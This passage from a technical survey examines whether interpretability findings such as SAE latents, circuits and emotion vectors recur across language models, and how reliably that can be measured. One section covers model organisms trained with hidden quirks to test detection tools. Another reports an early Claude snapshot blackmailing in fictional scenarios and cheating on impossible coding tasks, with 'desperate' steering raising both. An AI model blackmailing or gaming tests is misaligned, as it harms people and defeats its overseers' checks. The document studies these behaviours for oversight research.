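Both of these studies match SAEs after training them separately. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single dictionary for four models of about one billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because these models have different tokenizers, the method cuts each text into stretches that match across all four tokenizers and compares the activations at the end of each stretch. Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as number 500, is meant to represent the same thing in all four models. Half of the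 training steps use all four models jointly to select the active latents, and the other half use one randomly chosen model to select them for all four. Training also optimizes each model's latents to reconstruct the activations of the other three.

Ognev and colleagues then selected the latents for each model separately. Each model activated 128 latents per token, and on average 59 of these were common to all four models. The median correlation of a latent's activity across models was 0.785, which they report as 1.8 times that of SAEs trained separately and matched afterwards. The shared dictionary also outperformed two earlier methods for training one dictionary on several models, and it explained 96.6% as much variance as SAEs trained for each model alone.

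The results show that one dictionary can serve all four models, but the agreement is partly a product of training. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria for sharing. The baseline of separately trained SAEs may be more informative for someone with a finding from an ordinary SAE. If the shared dictionary's median is 0.785, then the baseline's median is roughly 0.44, well below the average of 0.68 that Wang and colleagues found for Pythia and Mamba. One possible reason is that the four models come from different developers and saw different data, as source and target models usually do. But Ognev and colleagues looked at only one layer per model, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

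Ognev and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from models that had no influence on the dictionary. They froze the dictionary and attached Hunyuan-1.8B, a Tencent model released after the dictionary was trained, by fitting only a new encoder and decoder. The reconstruction was as good as that of an SAE trained on Hunyuan alone. But the new encoder still learned to activate the same latents as the original four models, so this was not a blind test either.

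Ognev and colleagues also searched the dictionary for 13 kinds of concept that earlier interpretability work had reported, and kept a latent only if it responded to the concept in all four models. Most candidates failed, often because they tracked a related topic instead of the concept itself. Even a latent that has the same meaning in all four models may play a different role in each. Scores for a latent's effect on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models, which the researchers describe as partial functional alignment.

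### Running the same method twice

Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents matched between two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M. This is an example of *re-run agreement*, the share of latents that match when researchers run the same method twice on the same model.

The Hungarian algorithm can be used to measure how many latents two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) share. It pairs every latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The pairing is done separately for the encoder and the decoder, and a latent counts as shared if it has the same partner both times and meets a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. By this measure, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents.

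Work from 2024 had put the figure above 90% for GPT-2. It used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which encourage sparsity with a penalty on the latents' activity. Paulo and Belrose mostly used the newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. In their tests, agreement was lower for TopK than for ReLU. It fell further as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training.

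Many of the latents without a match have a clear meaning, so they aren't just noise. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other SAE was unrelated. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. A single SAE evidently misses many interpretable features, so a source latent may have no match in the target only because the target's SAE missed the feature.

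In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared in the other runs, counting a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but the rate varied widely between latents. Of all latents, 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

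Removing a set of stable latents hurt both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The ratio was meant to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. The unstable latents were mostly about surface form. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

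Together, the unstable latents still span a similar region of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions change. This could happen if several features lie in one plane. Many pairs of axes describe the plane equally well, so each SAE may learn a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 20 features lay in a single plane and the other 80 had no such restriction. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

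This may explain only some of the instability in real models, as the paper acknowledges. In GPT-2, the unstable latents also span a region far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space. Even if we found the same region in two models, we would therefore learn very little about any one feature in it.

Agreement between re-runs also depends on the type of SAE. At a similar level of sparsity, 81% of the latents were stable in a ReLU SAE and 52% in a TopK SAE, although the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well (an explained variance of 0.83 against 0.89). More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, which suggests that stability reflects something the model has learned. Many latents in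 these SAEs still received convincing automatic descriptions, so a plausible label is not evidence that a feature is real or that it will recur.

How many latents recur also depends on how much data the SAE was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. Even the smallest SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but their latents were often different, so good reconstruction doesn't show that individual latents are reproducible. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million.

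The two SAEs in each comparison were trained on different amounts of data, so these figures don't strictly measure agreement between re-runs. They may also be too high. Ghosh and colleagues print three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 latents to choose from, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random initial weights. The two latents numbered 2782 don't have similar directions, so the shared starting point may have produced that match.

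### Why a recurrence rate needs re-run agreement

Suppose someone finds that 27% of the latents from a source model have a match in a target model. Let $s$ be the share of the source's features that the target really has, and $a$ the re-run agreement. If the method finds a shared feature again with probability $a$ and never reports a false match, the measured rate is

$$r = s \times a$$

A match rate of 27% between two models doesn't show how similar their features are unless we also know the re-run agreement $a$. If $a$ is 30%, as for Llama 3 8B, a rate of 27% implies that the target has 90% of the source's features, compared with only 30% of them if $a$ is 90%.

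Among studies that compare latents across models, Wang and colleagues' makes it easiest to check how much of the measured difference comes from the SAEs, because it reports three comparisons on the same scale. A second SAE on the same Pythia model had an average best correlation of 0.806 with the first. A Pythia model trained from another seed scored 0.725, and Mamba scored 0.681. Mamba is therefore 0.319 short of a perfect score, but 0.194 of that gap appears when only the SAE changes. Changing the language model's seed adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds 0.044. By this rough accounting, about 60% of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba comes from the SAEs. The architecture's share may be slightly too low, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for the best match.

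Dividing by re-run agreement can still mislead, because the formula assumes that every feature is equally likely to come back, which Gerasimov and colleagues showed is false. In an extreme case, half of the source's latents always reappear and the other half never do, so $a$ is 50%. The measured rate is then 50% whether the target has all of the source's features or only the stable half, and the formula gives $s = 100\%$ in both cases. If a latent does not reappear even in its own model, a missing match in another model is no evidence either way. Before making a claim about a particular latent, researchers should retrain the SAE a few times on the source model to see whether the latent comes back.

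### From 5% to 90% for one pair of models

The unit and threshold can change a rate just as much. To illustrate, here is an invented sample of 20 latents and 20 neurons from one model, each with its best correlation in another. Of the latents, six have a best correlation of 0.97, six 0.80, six 0.45 and two 0.15. One neuron has 0.60, another has 0.45, and the remaining 18 have 0.265. I chose these numbers to fit the averages and shares that

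 Wang and colleagues report for Pythia and Mamba.

| Threshold | Latents counted as shared | Neurons counted as shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 0% |

With this sample, a paper could truthfully report that the two models share 5% of their components or 90%. Published results also vary with the threshold or criterion used. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, the final share of universal neurons was 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. For the same Pythia seeds, McCann reported 99% under one criterion and no more than 8% under the other. In one pair of dictionaries, Ghosh and colleagues found that the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% met the stricter criterion.

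The table below lists the main rates. The two entries from 2024 predate most of the work on re-run agreement.

| Study | Year | What differed | Unit and criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | 2024 | Model seed (GPT-2, Pythia-160M) | Neurons, excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.3–4.2% |
| Lan and colleagues | 2024 | Model size (Gemma-2-2B and 9B) | Filtered pairs of latents, SVCCA | 0.70 (random pairs: 0.009) |
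| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | 2025 | Model seed (GPT-2 small) | Neurons, excess correlation above 0.5 | 4.7%, rising to 5.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Architecture (Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M) | Neurons, best correlation above 0.4 | Under 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Architecture (same pair) | Latents, best correlation above 0.7 | Over 55% |
| Ognev and colleagues | 2026 | Model family (four models of about 1B) | Latents trained to be shared, median correlation | 0.785 |
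| Paulo and Belrose | 2025 | SAE seed only (Llama 3 8B) | Latents, encoder and decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 2025 | SAE seed only (Pythia-160M) | Same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 2026 | SAE seed only (GPT-2) | Latents, decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in 95% of runs | 52% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 2026 | SAE training data (Gemma-2-2B, 50M and 500M tokens) | Latents, encoder and decoder cosine above 0.7 | 29% |

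The largest model in any of these studies is Gemma-2-9B, with nine billion parameters, and the result for it is a similarity score for selected pairs. The largest models for which Wang and colleagues matched individual latents have 2.8 billion parameters. None of the studies measured a recurrence rate on a deployed frontier model. Developers have trained SAEs on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the method can be used on such models, but outsiders don't have access to the activations.

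## From a recurrence rate to confidence in one claim

Even a perfectly measured recurrence rate of 75% doesn't mean that a particular feature has a 75% chance of being in a particular deployed model. The rate describes many features in a handful of models. Someone usually picked the one feature in the claim for a reason, and the deployed model may differ from every model in the sample.

### The reference class

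In a hypothetical example, an SAE has 1,000 latents. Of these, 700 are simple, such as latents active on a single token, and 90% of them recur in other models. The other 300 respond to something more abstract, and only 40% of them recur. The overall rate is (630 + 120)/1,000, or 75%. But if the claim is that the target model has a latent for deceptive statements, the relevant rate is 40%, because that latent belongs with the abstract ones. Statisticians call the group used to calculate the rate the *reference class*.

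Real dictionaries may well look like this. Wang and colleagues found closer matches for simple latents than for complex ones, although some of the difference came from how they measured matches.

Researchers also prefer to study features they can interpret. These probably recur more often than average, since the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found were mostly easy to interpret. The average rate therefore probably underestimates the chance that an interpretable feature recurs. It probably underestimates the chance for important features too, since the latents that reappeared in nearly every run of Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. However, interpretable features may recur mainly because many of them are simple. In that case, being able to interpret an abstract feature is little evidence that it recurs.

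Selection for publication biases the estimate in the other direction. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, researchers test 100 candidate directions, 20 of which really represent the property they are looking for. Their test detects 80% of the real ones and wrongly passes 10% of the others, so they publish 16 real findings and 8 false ones. If 75% of the real findings recur and none of the false ones do, only 12 of the 24 published findings, or 50%, will recur.

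False findings can also appear to recur. If a flawed dataset produced the finding in the first model, the same dataset may well produce it in the second, even though neither model has the feature. A replication is more convincing if it uses new data as well as a new model.

Selective publication can also inflate the measured rate. Suppose ten teams look for a known circuit in ten new models and five find it. If all five publish but only one of the other teams does, the literature will show five successes in six attempts, or 83%, when the true rate is 50%.

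Trott suggests a way to choose a better reference class. Mechanisms are more likely to recur if they work directly on the units a model processes, such as sequences of tokens, and if they clearly help predict the next token. An attention head that looks one token back meets both conditions. A concept people defined in advance, such as deception, may meet neither, and most claims that matter for safety are about such concepts.

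### Dependence between models

Choosing which models to sample raises a similar problem. Trott describes a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and points out that the field has no clear idea what a representative sample of language models would be. Cognitive science has had a related problem, because it has long over-represented English speakers from Western industrialised countries.

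The open models that researchers study are far from independent. They share much of their training text and usually have the same basic architecture, and some developers train one model on the outputs of another (*distillation*). If a feature recurs in ten models because all ten learned from the same web pages, its recurrence is weaker evidence about a differently trained target than ten independent observations would be.

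A formula from survey statistics estimates how much less. If $n$ observations have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5, an illustrative value, count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

Now suppose that researchers look for a feature in ten models and find it in all ten. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of this happening with independent models is $(1-f)^{10}$, which drops to 5% when $f$ is 26%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 26%. With only 1.8 effective models, the bound is much weaker:

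$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26, \qquad 1 - 0.05^{1/1.8} \approx 0.81$$

Ten successes in ten are then compatible with a feature that four out of five models lack.

Using an effective number in this formula is only an approximation. A more careful calculation assumes that the failure rate varies between groups of related models, following a beta distribution, and that all ten models come from one group. It gives a bound of about 75%, so the conclusion is much the same.

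Adding more models of the same kind barely helps. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or 2, and successes in all 100 of 100 models would lower the bound only from 81% to 78%. Researchers would learn more from a few models with a different architecture, developer and training set.

### Evidence on how similar language models are

The formula needs the correlation between models in whether they have a given feature. The closest large-scale measurements instead show how often models make the same mistakes.

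*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, which suggests that shared lineage matters. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture.

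Outsiders may not know which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula above to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The difficulty of the items, which can make models err together, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent voters would have reached.

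Other tasks give even higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models estimating unknown quantities had a correlation of 0.83. This fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 once the analysis limited the influence of extreme values and removed a general trend with magnitude. In this study, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families, which is evidence that choosing models from different families is not enough to get independent observations.

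The table shows what ten successes in ten would establish if the recurrence of features had the same correlation as these errors.

| Correlation | Source of the value | Effective number of models | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 10 | 26% |
| 0.1 | Illustrative | 5.3 | 43% |
| 0.39 | Errors of nine judges | 2.2 | 74% |
| 0.5 | Illustrative | 1.8 | 81% |
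| 0.77 | Forecasting errors | 1.3 | 91% |

But features may be more or less correlated than errors. Two models can make the same mistake for different internal reasons, or share a mechanism and still give different answers. Even for answers, the effective number depends on what is measured. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 models provided about two effective votes when each answer was counted only as right or wrong. When the paper measured how varied the models' departures from human answers were, the panel was as diverse as 4.2 to 6.5 independent human answers. The bounds in the table are therefore best read as a reason not to assume independence, rather than as estimates for features.

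When the tested models share a lineage, their results are stronger evidence about a related model and weaker evidence about an unrelated one. Suppose, for illustration, that a feature is missing from half of all models on average and that the correlation within a group of related models is 0.5. After ten successes in one group, the calculation with varying failure rates gives an eleventh model from that group a 95% chance of having the feature, while the chance for a model from an unrelated group is still 50%. Knowing what a closed model has in common with the open ones would therefore help a great deal, but developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell.

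### Findings with several parts

Some findings carry over only if several components recur together. Suppose, again for illustration, that a circuit has five components and each recurs independently with probability 0.9. All five then recur with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. A high recurrence rate for single components can therefore make a circuit look more likely to carry over than it is.

If the components aren't independent, the whole circuit may recur more or less often than independence implies. Components often depend on each other, as when one attention head uses information that another supplies, and training may then produce both or neither. If the five components always occurred together, the whole circuit would recur in 90% of models. Some components are instead substitutes, because a network that has learned one way of doing a task gains less from learning another. Chughtai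 and colleagues found that toy networks solved the same task with different sets of matrices. In the worst case, each of the five components is missing from a different 10% of models, so only 50% of models have the complete circuit.

The connections between components must also recur. If the circuit has four connections, and each is present with probability 0.9 when the components it links are present, the probability of finding the whole circuit falls from 59% to $0.9^9$, or 39%, assuming independence.

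The premises of the argument from source to target combine in the same way. Someone might be 90% sure that the finding holds in the source, accept a recurrence rate of 75%, be 80% sure that the rate applies to models like the target, and be 70% sure that what recurs is the property they need. If each figure is conditional on the premises before it, the probability that the argument succeeds is $0.9 \times 0.75 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$, or about 38%. The target could have the property even if the argument fails, so 38% is a lower bound on the probability that the target has it. This bound is well below the 75% a reader might infer from the recurrence rate alone.

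### Why recurrence supports presence better than absence

Suppose, for illustration, that a small source model has 1,000 features, a larger target model has 3,000, and they share 600. Then 60% of the source's features are in the target, but only 20% of the target's features are in the source. Most published recurrence rates are of the first kind.

Suppose these features come from a pool of 10,000 that a language model could have. Before looking at the source, the chance that the target has a given feature is 3,000/10,000, or 30%. Finding the feature in the source doubles this to 60%. The target has 2,400 of the 9,000 features that the source lacks, so not finding a feature in the source lowers the chance only from 30% to 27%.

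Finding a feature in a small model is therefore some evidence that a large model has it, but failing to find it in the small model is hardly any evidence that the large model lacks it. This matters for safety because reassuring claims are often that a model lacks something, such as a representation of being under evaluation. Someone who inspects only the 600 shared features and finds nothing worrying could still be missing a worrying feature among the other 2,400.

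Real counts would be less clear-cut than this, because researchers choose how many latents an SAE has. The asymmetry could also reverse if the source were the larger model, but source models are usually small.

### The case that larger models converge

Frontier models are probably larger than any in the samples, so the measured rates could be too low or too high for them, depending on how internal structure changes as models grow.

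The best-known argument for optimism is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network processes text and another images. In their main test, they gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with those in a language model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

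Trott notes that if the hypothesis is right, larger language models may also arrive at more similar mechanisms. Trott's own data on attention heads that attend to the previous token fit this prediction. These heads tended to develop more similarly during training in pairs of larger models, though all the models were very small. The finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes also fits, although it concerns outputs rather than mechanisms.

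### Criticism of the evidence for convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. One popular score, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other, and ranges from 0 to 1. For two unrelated sets of random Gaussian activations with $n$ inputs and $d$ numbers per input, the expected score is roughly $d/(n+d)$, so wider models look more alike by chance. With 1,024 inputs, the expected score is about 0.5 when $d$ is 1,024 and 0.8 when $d$ is 4,096.

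Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances for a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which image and recalculating the score, including the search for the best pair of layers. They took the threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time and rescaled the observed score $s$:

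$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

An observed score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80, for instance, becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models are becoming more similar in which items they represent as close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry is converging.

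Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbour result shows much. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are about 1% of the collection, so two models can agree on them by sorting items into the same broad categories. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With that many candidates, the image closest to a picture of a car might show another car in the same pose, while the caption closest to the picture's own caption might describe the same make of car.

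They also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models, and it did not on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing the newer models' average for every model would have. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction. A recurrence rate measured in small models may likewise fail to hold in frontier models.

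In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) say the underlying problem is that the hypothesis is about a very strong form of agreement, while the overlap of neighbours tests for a much weaker one.

Most of this criticism concerns comparisons between text and images, but someone who reasons from Llama to a commercial assistant only needs language models to resemble each other, and the evidence for that is better. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models from different families the same image descriptions. The models' rankings of the similarities between items within a category had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These correlations measure agreement in overall geometry, not in particular features.

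### Similar inputs, different reasoning

Agreement between models may also depend on the stage of processing. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should carry over to other models, while findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't.

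That would be bad for audits, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The scores are raw CKA, without the correction that Gröger and colleagues recommend. The paper also gives a score of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The averages come from 14 models with at most 14 billion parameters. The paper used two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, to check a different result, that models resemble each other more on problems that most of them get wrong.

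Usama and Chang also found that untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 versus 0.612). Chance could account for much of the 0.864, since unrelated random activations with 4,096 numbers per input would score about 0.84 on 800 inputs. But the overlap of nearest neighbours, which hardly depends on how many numbers there are per input, showed the same pattern (0.59 for untrained models and 0.44 for trained ones). Some of the similarity between transformers therefore comes from their architecture and inputs, not from anything they learned. A high similarity score between two trained models is weak evidence of shared learned features without a comparison to untrained ones.

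### The case that new capabilities bring new features

A model that can do something no smaller model can do must compute something that smaller models don't, and it may need new features for this. This may have happened in Marks and Tegmark's three models, where only the largest had a truth direction that worked for both kinds of number comparison. Studying smaller models won't reveal a feature that first appears at a larger scale.

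This is compatible with convergence. Larger models could retain nearly everything small models have and add much more. In the earlier example, suppose the target grew from 3,000 features to 10,000 while its overlap with the source's 1,000 rose from 600 to 950 (illustrative numbers). The share of the source's features found in the target would rise from 60% to 95%, but the share of the target's features found in the source would fall from 20% to 9.5%. Scale could therefore make it safer to infer that the target has a feature found in the source, but riskier to infer that the target lacks a feature not found in the source.

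### Artificial source models

To test whether an interpretability technique can uncover hidden behaviour, researchers sometimes train a source model to have a known quirk and see whether the technique reveals it. They call such a model a *model organism*. They usually make one by further training a finished model on a small dataset about the quirk. Unwanted behaviour in a deployed model is more likely to come from its ordinary training, so a technique that works on a model organism may not work on a deployed model.

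In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 model organisms from two open models of about one billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

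The researchers used seven methods to train each quirk. Six trained the finished model further on example conversations, documents describing the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, included the quirk in the data for the DPO stage of the model's original training. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in what the tools found should therefore not simply reflect how strong the behaviour was.

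One of the tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to give plain-language answers to questions about another model's activations. The others were steering and two methods that translate activations into the words they make more likely. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

The tools' success varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Models trained with the realistic method were usually among the hardest to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had found to make quirks harder to detect, had no consistent effect.

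Distillation made a larger difference. Szablewski and colleagues used answers from the models with quirks to train 96 student models, each built on a different base model from its teacher's. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers did, but activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the models trained directly. When the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO, the rate was 5.6%. The researchers suggest that the usual training data leave an unnatural stylistic trace, which students don't pick up when they learn only from their teachers' answers. If so, a tool that works on standard model organisms may partly be detecting how researchers made them.

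Repeated runs can also give false confidence. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake-baking models with the data in a different order, the results barely changed. Someone who had repeated only one training method would have concluded that the tool's success rate was stable, although it depended heavily on the method. The team could repeat the training only for the cake-baking quirk, which the tools mostly failed to detect anyway, so this evidence is limited.

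These models are small and have harmless quirks, and Szablewski and colleagues think the base models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour such as deception. The exact success rates are unlikely to hold for a frontier model. The strongest results also generally came from comparing a model organism with the model it was made from, and a frontier model often has no counterpart that lacks the behaviour being studied.

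## Which features and directions carry over

Apart from neurons and latents that respond to single tokens, the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, a very broad feature, has the best evidence of recurring across models. Researchers studied it first in a closed commercial model, and others then repeated the work on open models, which is a rare sequence. Researchers have compared models less often on directions that concern behaviour more directly, such as truth or persona. For nearly all of these directions, the evidence that they exist is much better than the evidence about what they do.

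### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from Anthropic at the time. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, this came to 205,200 stories. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its residual-stream activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the *emotion vector* is

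$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

Subtracting the overall average removes what all the stories have in common. To remove other influences unrelated to emotion, the researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral texts, found the main directions along which those activations varied, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the stated dose varied between prompts. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

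Researchers use principal component analysis to study how such vectors are arranged. It finds the axis along which the vectors vary most, then the axis at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. In Claude, the first axis ordered the emotions mainly by *valence*, or how pleasant they are. The second tracked *arousal*, or how agitated they are, with fury at the high end and serenity at the low end. Psychologists have long used the same two dimensions to describe human emotion.

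Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors have a causal role. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more tended to score lower (−0.74). The team then steered with emotion vectors while the model read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector closely followed that vector's correlation with the scores without steering ($r = 0.85$). Vectors added at the same strength had opposite effects, so the comparison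 is also a rough control for specificity.

The most important results for safety concern misaligned behaviour. According to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, an early snapshot of the model blackmailed someone in 22% of runs of a set of fictional scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had similar effects on how often the model cheated on impossible programming tasks. Sometimes the "desperate" vector increased cheating without any visible emotion in the text to warn a reader. Anthropic suggests monitoring such vectors to detect when a model is close to misbehaving.

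### The same geometry in open models

Two studies have repeated the geometric analysis on open models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used Apertus-8B, whose training data are public, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which has had no assistant training. The table shows how closely the first two axes in each model correlate with human ratings of valence and arousal.

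| Model | Choice of layer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About two-thirds of the way through | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B (base) | Two-thirds of the way through, fixed in advance | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Best layer for each axis | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | Best layer for each axis | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Gemma-4-E4B's correlation of 0.83 doesn't show that its valence axis is clearer than Claude's, because Van der Ben and colleagues used a different set of human ratings and reported the highest correlation across dozens of layers and two sets of stories, which tends to raise the figure. Hollowell's comparison is more direct because it uses the original emotion list, story prompt and 45 rated words. With so few words, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma-2-27B's valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the gap between it and Claude's 0.81 could be chance.

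Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of stories, so the result concerns how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's fiction. Van der Ben and colleagues used stories written by Apertus and by Gemma. They found a peak valence correlation of at least 0.72 for each model with each set, so the valence axis doesn't depend on Claude's writing.

The layer where the axis appears differs between models. In Apertus-8B, the valence correlation was near zero through the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked early. With the stories from Apertus, it fell to almost nothing by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. Someone who copied the layer choice from the Claude study would have looked at about layer 28 and could easily have concluded that Gemma has no valence axis.

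Van der Ben and colleagues argue that the information about valence survives in those later layers, because the overall geometry remains similar from layer to layer (a CKA of at least 0.73). But this is raw CKA on only 171 items, and with that few items, even unrelated Gaussian activations with 2,000 numbers per token would be expected to score about 0.92. The valence information may have moved to another axis, but the score is not good evidence that it did.

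Arousal is less reliable. Its correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model with the stories from Apertus, and reached 0.45 and 0.41 with those from Gemma. Hollowell found a higher correlation, 0.67, but it depends on using all 171 emotions. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random subsets of 27, arousal moved off the second axis in two out of three subsets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated. Using fewer emotions probably also explains why another group, which used 27, found no single arousal axis in three assistant models.

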